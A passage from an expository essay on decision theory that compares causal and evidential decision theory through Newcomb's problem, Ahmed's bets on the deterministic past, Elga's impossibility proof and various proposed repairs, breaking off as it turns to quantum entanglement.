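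Bounded influence holds in both models. The predictor finished his work yesterday and could be on the Moon by now, and no signal leads from the act to what he did. The XOR automaton shows the same thing in miniature. A flip there shows up after 64 steps only in the two cells 64 places to either side, so if the rest of the row started as zeros, both of them copy the original cell. Anyone who sees one of them knows the other immediately, although flipping one could not affect the other for another 128 steps. An act can likewise be evidence about something far beyond its reach if both have a common cause. (Under deterministic laws, an early state of the whole world could play the part of c.)

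Of the five assumptions, only the independence of the act is at issue. As in the exam, the causal version holds and the probabilistic version fails. P(million | do(one box)) equals P(million), which is 0.5 in the example, but P(million | one box) is 0.99. Here the correlation is worth almost a thousand times as much as the money in the transparent box.

### Does the correlation give a reason?

Two-boxers think the small model with a single q is correct, because the contents of the opaque box are fixed and someone who could see inside would tell the chooser to take both boxes whether it was full or empty. They also compare refusing the thousand dollars to other cases where following a correlation looks foolish. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. If people with the parasite are more likely to pet a kitten, petting one is evidence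 of infection. EDT then recommends leaving the kitten alone, even though doing so does not cure the infection.

One-boxers think a model with a single q leaves out the fact that should decide the choice. The chooser expects to find the million if she takes one box and an empty box if she takes both, so a single q can't represent her expectations. Leslie (1991) imagines an exact double in another half of the universe. If I throw a stone, my double throws one too, so if I want a bird killed over there, I need only throw a stone here in the right way. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing". He accepts that it isn't true causation but thinks it is just as good for getting things done.

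One-boxers also ask why two-boxers aren't rich. Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. He said their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, because the predictor had reserved the money for irrational people. He concluded that one-boxers don't have to accept that a predictor could do this to anyone.

Lewis imagines a predictor who rewards whichever choice is irrational according to EDT. If taking one box is irrational, people who take one box will find the million, which makes taking one box better by EDT's own calculation. If taking both is irrational, people who take both will find the million, and taking both becomes better. If the choices tie, neither is irrational, so the predictor leaves nothing and taking both comes out 1,000 ahead, which contradicts the tie. Such a predictor is therefore impossible. A one-boxer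 can never knowingly face a situation in which people get rich by making choices that are irrational according to EDT, so she can go on treating the two-boxers' poverty as evidence against them. Lewis, himself a two-boxer, called the dispute a standoff.

Both theories have awkward results when the agent can do something before she chooses. Everitt and colleagues offer an agent a contract that costs 300,000 dollars and fines her 2,000 if she later takes both boxes. If the offer comes before the prediction, a causal agent signs. The fine makes her take one box, so the predictor will probably leave the million, and she can expect about 690,000 after paying for the contract, instead of 11,000 without it. But an evidential agent would take one box without paying for a contract. The evidential agent, however, refuses to look inside the opaque box before choosing, even when looking is free, because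 she would then take both boxes whatever she saw, and the predictor would have foreseen this.

Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by whether its followers win, and they count taking one box and petting the kitten as winning. CDT takes both boxes and EDT doesn't pet the kitten, so they conclude that neither theory is the final answer. A two-boxer could reply that she did win, because she left with 1,000 more than she could have had by choosing differently. Whether she won depends on whether her payoff is compared with what she could have had or with what one-boxers get, and the test leaves that open.

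### Deciding before the prediction

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), Spohn argues that a causal theorist should take one box. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but came to find the two-boxers' complaint that the problem rewards irrationality self-pitying. His argument depends on separating the act from the decision, by which he means the whole state of beliefs and desires that results in an intention. Spohn's *reflexive* decision graph includes the decision along with the acts and events found in an ordinary decision graph.

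He introduces the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone 10,000 dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks her intention at midnight, and the money doesn't depend on whether she drinks. By noon she has no reason to drink, so it seems she can't honestly form the intention. If she really makes the decision at noon, after the scan, the best decision is not to drink. But if she can decide before midnight and refuse to reconsider, her decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. She should then decide to drink, because the 10,000 dollars is worth a few bad hours.

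Spohn treats the boxes in the same way. In Eells's graph, some unidentified earlier factor causes both the prediction and the decision, and the decision causes the act. Since the chooser knows her decision, the best act is to take both boxes. In Spohn's graph, the decision causes both the prediction and the act. Deciding on one box then makes the million likely, through ordinary causes that run forwards in time.

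We can get a smaller model by removing the decision from this graph, using Spohn's general rule for removing a variable C. If A causes C and C causes B, the smaller graph has an arrow from A to B. If C causes both A and B, it also has an arrow between them. Spohn proves that, apart from special coincidences in the probabilities, two variables with no arrow between them in the smaller graph have none in the larger one either. The reverse doesn't hold, because an arrow in the smaller graph may stand for a direct effect, an indirect effect or a common cause that the modeller left out.

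Removing the decision from the graph for Newcomb's problem leaves an arrow between the act and the prediction. Spohn points it from the act to the prediction, although the prediction came first. The smaller model takes the act as an input, so it must delete every arrow into the act. If the arrow ran from the prediction to the act, it would be deleted too, and the model would no longer reflect the decision's influence on the prediction. The backward arrow therefore represents the common cause of the act and the prediction, which is the decision, and doesn't imply that the act changes the past. Maximising expected utility in this model means taking only one box.

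Spohn counts a correlation only when the decision itself produces it, so his view isn't EDT. If a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking is harmless, he advises anyone who wants to smoke to do so. But if the desire itself causes cancer, independently of smoking, he thinks a rational person will neither have the desire nor smoke.

Spohn admits a weak point in his account of the boxes. Someone who first hears about them while standing in front of them doesn't seem to have decided yesterday. He suggests that she may have been committed to taking one box all along, simply by being rational, and that deliberating only reveals the commitment. He compares this to beliefs we hold without having thought about them, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. If she wasn't already committed, the prediction isn't an effect of her decision, and the argument for taking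 both boxes applies again.

Spohn also assumes that the chooser knows which decision state she is in. By Eells's reasoning, that knowledge should make the act uninformative about the prediction. Spohn removes the knowledge before calculating expected utilities because he holds that beliefs about one's own decision play no part in reaching it. This is plausible for someone who is still deciding, but harder to accept for a chooser who, on Spohn's account, settled the matter long ago and is only finding out what she settled.

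His graph fits Ismael's view that a chooser sets her decision and the act follows from it. But if the decision is the input, the chooser can't say what it affects until she knows when she made it.

### Possibilities that a chooser can ignore

People leave out possibilities as well as places. Someone deciding what to do in the rain doesn't usually consider what would happen if it were dry. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, gives two conditions under which this is safe. A *finite factored set* is a finite set of possible worlds, one for each combination of values of some factors. Two coins, for example, give four worlds. The *history* of a question is the smallest set of factors that fixes its answer. The history of "Did the first coin land heads?" is the first coin, while the history of "Do the coins match?" is both coins. Two questions are *orthogonal*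 if their histories have no factor in common. Garrabrant proves that two questions are orthogonal exactly when their answers are independent however we assign probabilities to each factor separately.

Let A be the question of what the agent chooses, W everything about the world that she cares about, and E the event she would like to take for granted. She can safely assume E if

1. A is orthogonal to whether E happens, and
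2. given that E does not happen, A is orthogonal to W.

In the rain example, A is what she will do if it rains. Her choice has no bearing on whether it rains, and if it stays dry, what she would have done in the rain makes no difference to her. So she can plan as if rain were certain.

Transparent Newcomb, which Garrabrant takes from Drescher, violates the first condition. Both boxes are now transparent, and the predictor put the million in the second box if and only if he predicted that the chooser would take only that box on seeing it full. She sees the million. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, because she already knows what they contain. But whether the second box is full depends on what she would do on seeing it full, so she can't treat her choice as unconnected with the event she is assuming. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, people disposed to take both boxes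 average 11,000 dollars. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that people committed to leaving the thousand when the second box is full average 990,010 dollars.

If the predictor tried to predict only whether she would take one box, she could decide to take one box only when the second is empty. Every prediction would then be wrong, just as with the box that flashes the colour nobody typed. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making the prediction depend on her rule for responding to a full box, which seeing what he did can't change.

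Counterfactual mugging, due to Vladimir Nesov, violates the second condition. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the chooser for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, he gives her 10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and he asks for the money. Her choice has no bearing on the coin, so the first condition holds. But her willingness to pay decides whether she gets 10,000 if the coin lands heads, which is the possibility she would like to ignore. With a perfect predictor, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars before the toss. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs 100 and brings in nothing.

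These two conditions resemble the proposal's assumptions that the outside is independent of the act and that value is separable. The first condition, however, is stricter than a causal theorist needs. Garrabrant interprets it to mean that the choice can't affect E, but in a causal diagram orthogonality corresponds to the choice and E having no common ancestor. The parasite influences both whether someone pets the kitten and whether she is infected, so by this test she can't safely assume that she is healthy, even though petting the kitten doesn't infect anyone. A two-boxer could accept the definition and still deny that a shared factor is a reason to act differently.

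Garrabrant presents these applications as speculative. He also suggests that agents may assume orthogonality to make decisions manageable, even when it is only approximately true.

### What does the act affect?

The proposal tells a chooser to model her act and the things it affects. Everitt and colleagues show how much this leaves to the modeller. In their *physicalistic* model, the agent is part of the environment, and a hidden state s influences both her act a and what she then observes, e:

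P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

The hidden state has the same role as the teacher in the exam, so EDT uses P(s | a) for it and CDT uses P(s). Savage's theory needs a probability for each result given each act, but has no rule for whether to calculate it from P(s | a) or P(s).

Everitt and colleagues model Newcomb's problem with a hidden state s, which is whether the opaque box is full, and give a full box a probability of one half. CDT then values taking one box at 500,000 and taking both at 501,000. But we could instead use a model with only one possible hidden state, in which chance determines the contents after the act, and the million appears 99% of the time after taking one box and 1% of the time after taking both. An observer would see exactly the same frequencies of acts and results. EDT's answer stays the same, but CDT now values the choices at 990,000 and 11,000 and recommends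 taking one box. Everitt and colleagues say there is no agreed general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

So a chooser can't learn what her act affects from the statistics alone. In Newcomb's problem, the missing information is that the predictor filled the box or left it empty yesterday. For the twins, it is much less clear what the missing information would be.

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories using *mechanised* causal graphs. Each ordinary variable in these graphs has a mechanism, a second variable that determines how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism of an act is the chooser's decision rule, and the predictor's mechanism depends on that rule. Theories differ in whether they condition on a variable or set it, and in whether that variable is the act or the rule. Theories for choosing an act take into account what the chooser has observed,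 while theories for choosing a rule, called *updateless* theories, ignore it.

The classification also distinguishes physical effects from logical ones. Suppose the twins are computer programs with identical source code. Changing the first twin's rule could mean changing what the code does on that one machine, a physical effect that leaves the second twin unchanged. It could also mean changing what the code does wherever it runs, a change to both twins that MacDermott and colleagues call a logical effect. The last row of the table is their reading of functional decision theory, which treats a choice as fixing the behaviour of every copy of the chooser's decision procedure.

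| Calculation | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act (EDT) | One box | Both | Refuse |
| Set the act, physical effects (CDT) | Both | Both | Take |
| Set the act, logical effects | One box | Both | Refuse |
| Condition on the rule | One box | One box | Refuse |
| Set the rule, physical effects | One box | One box | Take |
| Set the rule, logical effects | One box | One box | Refuse |

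The fifth row is the closest to setting c in the larger model. Under it, the chooser in Newcomb's problem takes one box because the prediction depends on her rule, but the twin still takes the thousand because the second twin's rule depends on the shared code and not on hers. To get the other answer by setting something physical, the twin would have to set the shared code, which nobody can do from inside one of the machines.

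In the ordinary Newcomb problem, a chooser can identify what her act physically affects without first deciding between these theories. One-boxers and two-boxers agree that taking a box doesn't change what is in it. They disagree about whether a model for making decisions may treat everything the act doesn't affect as fixed, so including only what the act affects already assumes the two-boxers' answer. If she takes her decision or her rule as the input instead of her act, the prediction may also count as one of the input's physical effects, even though the physics is the same. In the twin case, even the word "affects" can be read in two ways.

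The theories also need different evidence. For EDT, she could watch similar people make the same choice and record how they fare. For CDT, she would need an experiment that assigns acts at random in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. For the fifth row, she would need one that assigns rules. MacDermott and colleagues say that no one yet knows, even in principle, how to measure logical effects by observation and experiment. A chooser who wants to count her twin among the things she affects has to rely on her understanding of the code they share.

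## A bet on the distant past under deterministic laws

The predictor in Newcomb's problem examines the chooser and may misread her. The philosopher Arif Ahmed designed a case that replaces the predictor with the past. Under deterministic laws, the past determines her choice with no possibility of error.

In the version in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie has to take one of two bets. Both are on P, the proposition that the state of the world yesterday was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

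| Act | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie believes that she is free to take either bet, and also that a determining cause of her choice existed at every past time. She can't affect yesterday, so CDT gives P the same probability p for both bets:

Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 dominates Bet 2 and is better by 9 dollars whatever p is. But if Suzie takes Bet 1, yesterday's state did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses a dollar. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins a dollar. She knows all this before she chooses. The cells with 10 dollars describe outcomes she is certain cannot happen, and CDT's preference for Bet 1 comes entirely from those cells. EDT values Bet 1 at −1 and Bet 2 at 1, so it recommends Bet 2, as Ahmed does.

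After losing her dollar, Suzie could use the two-boxer's defence and point out that P was false, so Bet 2 would have cost her $10. This defence is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem because it relies on a history that the laws rule out, in which yesterday was the same but she took Bet 2.

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, give an example with higher stakes. Simone is 99% confident of a proposition H about the past. If she bets on H, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. She also knows that H and the laws together determine that she will not bet. CDT values betting at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, but if she bets and the laws hold, H is false and she loses $10. Some causal theorists would still tell her to bet. Sandgren and Williamson call them "die-hard" and ask why anyone should do something that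 pays only if the laws are broken.

### What would have happened otherwise

The versions of CDT that use conditionals depend on what would have happened if the chooser had acted differently. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara describes the difficulty that deterministic laws create for the standard theory of such conditionals. If anything in the present were different, either something would have violated the laws or the distant past would have been different.

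Lewis chose the violation. On his account, if Suzie had taken the other bet, the past would have been the same until shortly before her choice, when a small "miracle" (an event contrary to our laws) would have changed the course of history. P would have been no different, so CDT recommends Bet 1. The philosopher Cian Dorr instead keeps the laws intact, so the whole past would have been slightly different. On this view, P would have been true if she had taken Bet 2 and false if she had taken Bet 1. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's discussion of Ahmed's book, points out that a version of CDT based on Dorr's conditionals would recommend Bet 2, as Ahmed wants.

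But each view fails for some other bet. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment replaces P with the proposition that the laws lead from the particular state the world was actually in yesterday, whichever state that was, to Suzie taking Bet 2. On Dorr's view, the laws would have been the same whatever Suzie did, so whether this new proposition is true does not depend on her choice. CDT then recommends Bet 1 again, and she still expects to lose.

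Lewis's view goes wrong when the bet is about the laws. Suppose someone who cares only about telling the truth has to assert or deny a deterministic theory L, and that L would be true if they asserted it. Then yesterday's state and L together entail that they assert it. On Lewis's view, if they had denied L instead, yesterday would have been the same, so L would have been false and the denial true. The denial would therefore be true whenever the assertion would be, so CDT can never rank the assertion above the denial, however strong the evidence for L.

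### Two questions that cannot both have the answer yes

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that no decision theory in a very wide class gives both of two verdicts that a causal decision theorist would like. The first is that if you care only about speaking the truth and are confident that a deterministic theory is true, rationality requires you to say it is true when asked. The second is that rationality requires you to take both boxes in problems like Newcomb's.

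Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, sets out the proof using an agent who can raise her hand or keep it down. She is highly confident in a deterministic theory, D. H is the proposition that the world began in a state that, under D, leads to her raising her hand. The payoffs below use a million and a thousand dollars, as in Newcomb's problem.

| Act | First problem | Second problem |
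|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $1 if D is true | $1,000,000 if H is true |
| Keep it down | $1 if D is false | $1,000 more than for raising it, whether or not H is true |

In the first problem, raising her hand amounts to asserting D. In the second, keeping it down amounts to taking both boxes.

Elga's result covers every *suppositional* theory, meaning one that evaluates an act with the probabilities that result from supposing that one does it. EDT and the usual forms of CDT are all suppositional, although they differ in how supposing an act changes the probabilities. Assume that D keeps a probability of 0.9 whether she supposes that she raises her hand or that she keeps it down, so that raising it is the better act in the first problem. If she supposes that she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is true too, so H has a probability of at least 0.9. If she supposes that she keeps it down,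 D can be true only if H is false, so H has a probability of at most 0.1. In the second problem, raising her hand is then worth at least 900,000 dollars and keeping it down at most 101,000, so she has to take one box.

The general proof does not depend on particular numbers. Let a be the probability of "D and H" on the supposition that she raises her hand, and let d be the probability of "H and not D" on the supposition that she keeps it down. The desired answer to the first problem requires a > d. The desired answer to the second requires a ≤ d if it is to hold however small the thousand is compared with the million. These requirements are incompatible, so *Confession of a causal decision theorist* concludes that causal theorists must answer no to one of the questions or give up suppositional theories.

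### A probability without a utility

The philosopher Toby Solomon found a problem earlier in the calculation. Suppose Suzie gives a probability of 0.3 to the state in which the past and the laws determine that she takes Bet 2. To evaluate Bet 1, she needs the utility of taking Bet 1 in that state, but no possible world fits that description, so the utility is undefined. She can't drop the term, because the state still has a probability of 0.3 when she considers Bet 1. This follows from the reasoning that supports taking both boxes, since Bet 1 has no influence on the past. The expected utility of Bet 1 is therefore undefined, and it would still be undefined if the probability were 0.001.

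*Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* (2021) calls this a problem about predetermination because it depends on whether the past determines this particular choice, not on whether chance events occur elsewhere in the universe. The problem remains if we treat her as choosing a decision rather than the act that follows it, because the past might determine the decision too. It also affects choices that aren't about determinism, such as whether to take an umbrella, as long as the chooser thinks the past might determine them. EDT avoids the problem because the probability of the troublesome state given Bet 1 is zero.

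Pruss (2010), in *Causal Decision Theory and Determinism*, had made a similar observation about someone who is certain of determinism. At least one of the two utilities she is trying to estimate is undefined, so Pruss concluded that she cannot consistently deliberate. Solomon's version is more general because it requires only that determinism be possible.

Solomon describes three ways out and a cost for each:

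1. She could assume that the past does not determine her present choice and give every state in which it does a probability of zero. But she may have good evidence that it does.
2. She could give a probability of zero only to the impossible combinations of act and state, and move their probability to the other states. The probabilities of the states then vary with the act even though the act doesn't influence them, and she can no longer take both boxes unconditionally.
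3. She could give the impossible combinations a utility, by asking what would happen if she took Bet 1 even though the past and the laws determined Bet 2. This makes the sum well defined, but it puts the 10-dollar win back into the calculation and leads her to take Bet 1.

Newcomb's problem illustrates the second option. Suppose the chooser is certain that the past determines her choice, thinks both choices equally likely, and trusts the predictor to be right 99% of the time. When she evaluates taking one box, she discards the states in which the past makes her take both and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The million then has probability 0.99, compared with 0.01 when she evaluates taking both boxes. These are the probabilities EDT uses, so she takes one box.

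She could move the discarded probability in some other way. Solomon mentions a rule that moves it only between states with the same prediction, which preserves two-boxing in this case. But Elga's proof applies to any probabilities she ends up with, and it shows that none of them support both the truthful answer in his first problem and two-boxing in his second.

Solomon presents this as a challenge to causal theorists, not a refutation. Still, it shows that a causal theorist must choose something to give up even before anyone offers her a strange bet.

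### Selective causal decision theory

Sandgren and Williamson want to keep CDT's reasoning about the boxes but reject its advice to Simone. In their theory, *Selective Causal Decision Theory*, the chooser first identifies combinations of act and state that are not worth taking seriously, for example because she is certain that they would violate the laws. Next, for each act, she sets aside the states she has excluded for that act and rescales the probabilities of the others. Then she calculates expected utility as CDT does.

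For Suzie, the first step excludes the combinations of Bet 1 with P true and Bet 2 with P false. That leaves one state for each act, so Bet 1 is worth −1 and Bet 2 is worth 1. Sandgren and Williamson deny that this is EDT under another name. In their view, Suzie ignores the 10-dollar win because she can't break the laws, which makes trying to win it futile, and not because taking Bet 1 would be bad news about the past.

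This is a version of Solomon's second option, which gives up two-boxing, but Sandgren and Williamson keep two-boxing by restricting what counts as a state. Their states specify only how outcomes depend on acts, and Newcomb's problem has two, one for a full box and one for an empty box. Neither state rules out an act, so the chooser discards nothing and takes both boxes. But if she splits each state according to what the past makes her do, the same rescaling leads her to take one box. The theory therefore recommends two-boxing only if she describes the problem coarsely. Sandgren and Williamson accept that the description matters, but a chooser who believes in determinism may wonder why she should leave that belief out.

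Kment offers a case in which Selective CDT seems to give the wrong answer. A coin tossed yesterday had a 0.6 chance of landing tails. Suzie can now take Bet 1, which pays a dollar if P is true or the coin landed heads, or Bet 2, which pays a dollar if P is true and the coin landed tails. If she takes Bet 1, P is false, so she wins only on heads, with a probability of 0.4. If she takes Bet 2, P is true, so she wins on tails, with a probability of 0.6. Bet 2 therefore looks better. But winning and losing are both lawful outcomes of each bet, so on Kment's reading Selective CDT considers both. If P has a probability of one half, the theory gives Bet 1 a 0.7 chance of winning and Bet 2 a 0.3 chance. Excluding combinations of acts and states instead of outcomes changes these figures to about 0.57 and 0.43, which still favors Bet 1.

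Sandgren and Williamson also leave open how sure the chooser must be that an outcome would violate the laws. If only certainty counts, Suzie should go back to Bet 1 if she is only 99% sure that P settles her choice. If high confidence is enough, the theory needs a threshold, and any threshold looks arbitrary.

### Holding fixed whatever the decision does not affect

Kment thinks causal theorists have misunderstood why causes matter. In one of his examples, you and Mary each have a button, and the first press of either will improve the world tomorrow morning. You are certain that Mary will press hers this evening. If you press yours first, you will cause the improvement. But it will come either way, so if you don't care who causes it, neither choice is better. Kment evaluates an act by the outcome it leads to given all the facts that your decision doesn't affect, including Mary's press.

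They also include the past, the laws, and the fact, of which Suzie is certain, that the laws allow Bet 1 only if P is false. If she holds this fact fixed while considering Bet 1, she leaves the 10-dollar win out of her calculation.

This leaves the question of what to do if the unaffected facts rule out one of the acts. Kment's answer is to evaluate each act on the assumption that they allow it. The value of an act is then a mixture,

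U(A) = q · E(A) + (1 − q) · C(A)

where E(A) is its value under EDT if the unaffected facts settle the choice, C(A) is its value under CDT if they don't, and q is the probability that they settle it, given that they allow A. Someone who is certain of determinism should therefore follow EDT, and someone who is certain that her choice is open should follow CDT.

In Newcomb's problem, the mixture favors taking one box even if the chooser thinks predetermination very unlikely. Suppose she thinks both acts equally likely and the predictor 99% accurate, whether or not the past settles her choice. Taking one box is better by 979,000 if the past settles her choice, and taking both is better by 1,000 if it doesn't. One box is therefore better overall once q exceeds 1/980, which happens when she gives predetermination a probability of about 0.2%. Few people are that confident that the past leaves their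 choices open, so on Kment's theory most people should take one box. He accepts that the dominance argument for taking both boxes fails in such cases, and cites Suzie's bets as independent evidence against it.

Critics of similar views have objected to a sudden jump in how acts are valued. If the chooser is certain that the past gives one of her acts a chance of 0.9999 without settling which she does, Kment's theory values one box at 500,000 and both at 501,000. If she becomes certain that the past settles it, the values change to 990,000 and 11,000. Kment replies that the jump follows from evaluating each act on the assumption that it is possible, since an act with a chance of 0.0001 is possible and an act with no chance is not. The jump remains strange even so, because no experiment could tell her whether the chance is exactly 1 or only very close to it. The mixture makes this less of a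 problem in practice, because someone who is unsure changes her valuation gradually as q changes.

### Keeping both the past and the laws

Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, wants to be able to accept two conditionals: if Suzie had chosen differently, there would have been no miracle, and if she had chosen differently, the distant past would have been the same. Lewis denies the first and Dorr denies the second. Gallow argues that standard theories have to deny one of them, and that denying either causes trouble for CDT.

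No possible world can make both "the past would have been the same" and "the laws would have been the same" true, because of the contradiction behind the global-predictions problem. An account that accepts both conditionals must therefore change how we reason with conditionals, so that we can't infer from these two everything that the past and the laws jointly entail.

In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz points out that we control neither the past nor the laws, but we cannot hold both fixed while varying the choice. An account like Gallow's must specify which joint consequences of the past and the laws to drop, and a theory that calculates expected utility must do so without assigning positive probability to a contradiction.

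In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren suggest doing this by adding impossible worlds to the standard theory of conditionals. The past and the laws can then stay the same while the choice differs, because an impossible world does not have to be consistent. This deals with bets on the laws, since denying L no longer makes L false. But Kment points out that ordinary CDT with impossible worlds still gives the wrong answer about bets on the past. If P stays the same whichever bet Suzie takes, Bet 1 is again 9 dollars better. Williamson and Sandgren agree that they also need Selective CDT.

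### Probabilities that change during deliberation

Fusco accepts Elga's proof but denies that it refutes CDT. The proof uses the same probabilities in both problems, but Fusco argues that a chooser's probabilities can change while she deliberates. As she becomes more confident that she will perform an act, she also becomes more confident that a reliable predictor predicted it, and the laws of nature are the most reliable predictor. When her probabilities change, CDT's valuations change too, which is called *decision dependence*.

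In one of Fusco's examples, a predictor has left 10 dollars in Hoboken if she predicted that you would stay there, or 15 dollars in Secaucus if she predicted that you would go there. If p is your probability of going, then under CDT going is worth 15p dollars and staying is worth 10(1 − p). At p = 0.25, staying is better, because it is worth 7.50 dollars and going is worth 3.75. But as you ride the bus towards Secaucus, p rises, and once it passes 0.4, going is better. In an earlier theory of deliberation by Brian Skyrms, probabilities move only towards whichever act currently looks better, so from p = 0.25 you would stay in Hoboken. Fusco would also allow you to go, since you will be certain on arrival that you chose well.

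Now suppose the predictor puts 20 dollars in your bank account if she predicts that you will stay, and you can get another 5 dollars by going. This is a small Newcomb problem, and going is better by 5 dollars whatever p is. So someone who starts with the same probabilities can end up confident of staying in the first case and of going in the second. Fusco argues that someone can similarly raise her hand in Elga's first problem and keep it down in his second.

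If she faces both problems at once, she can't have two sets of probabilities. But the payoffs add up to a new problem, which Fusco notes is a Newcomb problem only if the sure gain from keeping her hand down exceeds the prize for being right about D. Otherwise, CDT can recommend either act without changing its recommendation about the boxes.

Whatever her probabilities have become, neither keeping the past fixed nor keeping the laws fixed gives the answer Elga wants in both of his problems. Suppose that in the first problem she has become almost certain that she will raise her hand, and that she gives D a probability of 0.9. D and H together exclude keeping her hand down, so to compare that act with raising it, she has to move the 0.9 she gives to "D and H" to other worlds. If she keeps the past fixed, she moves it to worlds where D is false, and keeping her hand down is the better act. If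 she keeps the laws fixed, she moves it to worlds with a different past, and raising her hand is better, as Elga wants. But in the second problem, keeping the laws fixed makes her take one box, which is not the answer he wants.

Fusco argues that CDT need not decide whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had chosen otherwise. In a version of the Hoboken example where the predictor uses the laws, the payoffs depend only on what she predicted, so the question makes no difference to the choice. It does matter in Elga's problems, because the payoffs depend on the laws in one and on the past in the other.

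### A local model of the bet

Modeling only a subsystem avoids these problems in ordinary choices. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can use two states, rain and no rain. Many complete states of the world include rain, and under the laws, she takes the umbrella in some of them and leaves it in others. Every combination of act and weather is therefore possible, and each has a utility. She doesn't need to assume that her choice is open, as in Solomon's first option, or to imagine a miracle, because her model includes too little of the past to determine what she will do.

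Solomon would not accept this as a full solution. He assumes that CDT should give an act the same value however finely we divide the states, so if the fine division gives an undefined value, the coarse one should too. The chooser still believes that the past may have settled her choice, even if her model leaves that out. A defender of the local model could reply that the chooser needs only its rule f, provided that whatever settles her choice affects how wet she gets only through that choice. If she tends to take an umbrella only on days when she also walks further, the model has the familiar problem of omitting a relevant variable. She can fix this by adding the distance, without adding the complete state of the world.

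Suzie's bets are different because P is about the complete state of the world yesterday. If her model leaves P out, it doesn't determine how much she wins. If she adds P as a single boundary variable, the model has two states and two acts, making it as small as the umbrella model, but she has to choose between two ways of using it. She could set the act and keep P's probability the same, as the assumption that the act is an input allows. This recommends Bet 1, on the basis of two cells she knows are impossible. Or she could keep the link between P and her act. This recommends Bet 2, but it restores the rule a = α(b), which the proposal was supposed to leave out.

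Deleting that rule is usually harmless. If tiredness makes the student less likely to study, we can imagine someone making him study even when he is tired. But in Suzie's case, the connection that the proposal cuts is logical as well as causal. No one could make her take Bet 1 while the past and the laws determined that she would take Bet 2, because that combination is contradictory.

A bookmaker can't settle the bet by inspecting yesterday's complete state and calculating its consequences, but if he shares Suzie's belief in determinism, he can infer whether P was true from which bet she takes. He then collects a dollar if she takes Bet 1 and pays her a dollar if she takes Bet 2. His payment is an ordinary effect of her choice, so a model that includes only Suzie, the bookmaker and the money gives the right payoffs, and CDT recommends Bet 2.

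So the case causes trouble only if her payoff depends on P in some other way. A bookmaker might have worked out P before she chose, which would make him a predictor like Newcomb's. Or she might care whether P is true, just as the person in Elga's first question cares about speaking the truth. In the second case, the assumption of separable value fails because she values a relation between her act and the whole past, which no bookmaker or machinery could bring inside the subsystem.

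### Can decision theory leave such bets aside?

Some causal theorists reply that Suzie doesn't face a real decision. Jordan Howard Sobel argued that someone in her position can't consistently think that both acts are open to her. Sandgren and Williamson object that if this were right, a determinist could never think that two acts were open, and so would never face a decision.

Joyce's version of the reply is closer to the subsystem proposal. According to Sandgren and Williamson, he allows that taking an umbrella is a real choice when the states are rain and no rain, but not when each state also specifies what the laws make the chooser do. Suzie can't use coarser states because her prizes depend on the finer ones. Fusco has some sympathy with this reply, and also doubts that a chooser faces a decision if she can't become justifiably confident of whichever act she likes.

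But some of these bets are plainly better than others. Sandgren and Williamson describe a case with three possible pasts. In one, the agent takes the second act and gains 100. In the other two, the agent takes the first act, losing 100 in one and gaining 200 in the other. Barbara is practically certain that the first act would come with the loss, and Ian is practically certain that it would come with the gain. It seems that Barbara should take the second act and Ian the first, but a theory that doesn't count this as a decision has no recommendation for either of them.

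Ignoring only the deterministic states can be worse than giving no advice. In a case from Kment, betting on determinism wins a million dollars if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. Betting on indeterminism loses a million dollars if determinism is true and wins one dollar if it is false. Someone who sets aside the possibility of determinism, because she thinks it would leave her no real choice, will bet on indeterminism to win the dollar. If she is 99% confident of determinism, that bet has an expected loss of about $990,000.

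A defender of subsystems could set Suzie's bets aside for a more modest reason. The method applies only when the payoff depends on the subsystem, and hers doesn't. This doesn't imply that she has no choice or that neither bet is better. But the defender would be conceding that modeling a subsystem is a method for making some decisions, not an account of what a decision is. A determinist who wants to state the true laws of nature has an ordinary aim, yet she would need some other theory to conclude that she should say what she believes.

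## Entangled particles: a world whose state does not split into parts

A model that contains only Suzie, the bookmaker and the money assumes that we can describe their state without describing anything else. This was easy in the cellular automaton, because the state of a row is a list of what its cells contain. In quantum mechanics, two systems can have a joint state that no list of separate states describes. The proposal's rule s′ = f(s, b, a) needs a value for s, so we have to ask whether part of such a world has anything that could serve as s.

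### Two photons with one state

A photon's polarisation is the direction in which its electric field oscillates. It is an example of a *qubit*, a quantum system for which a measurement has two possible results. Write |H⟩ for a horizontal photon and |V⟩ for a vertical one. A photon can also be in a *superposition* a|H⟩ + b|V⟩, in which case a measurement gives H with probability |a|² and V with probability |b|². If two photons each have a state of their own, their joint state is a product:

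(a|H⟩ + b|V⟩)(c|H⟩ + d|V⟩) = ac|HH⟩ + ad|HV⟩ + bc|VH⟩ + bd|VV⟩

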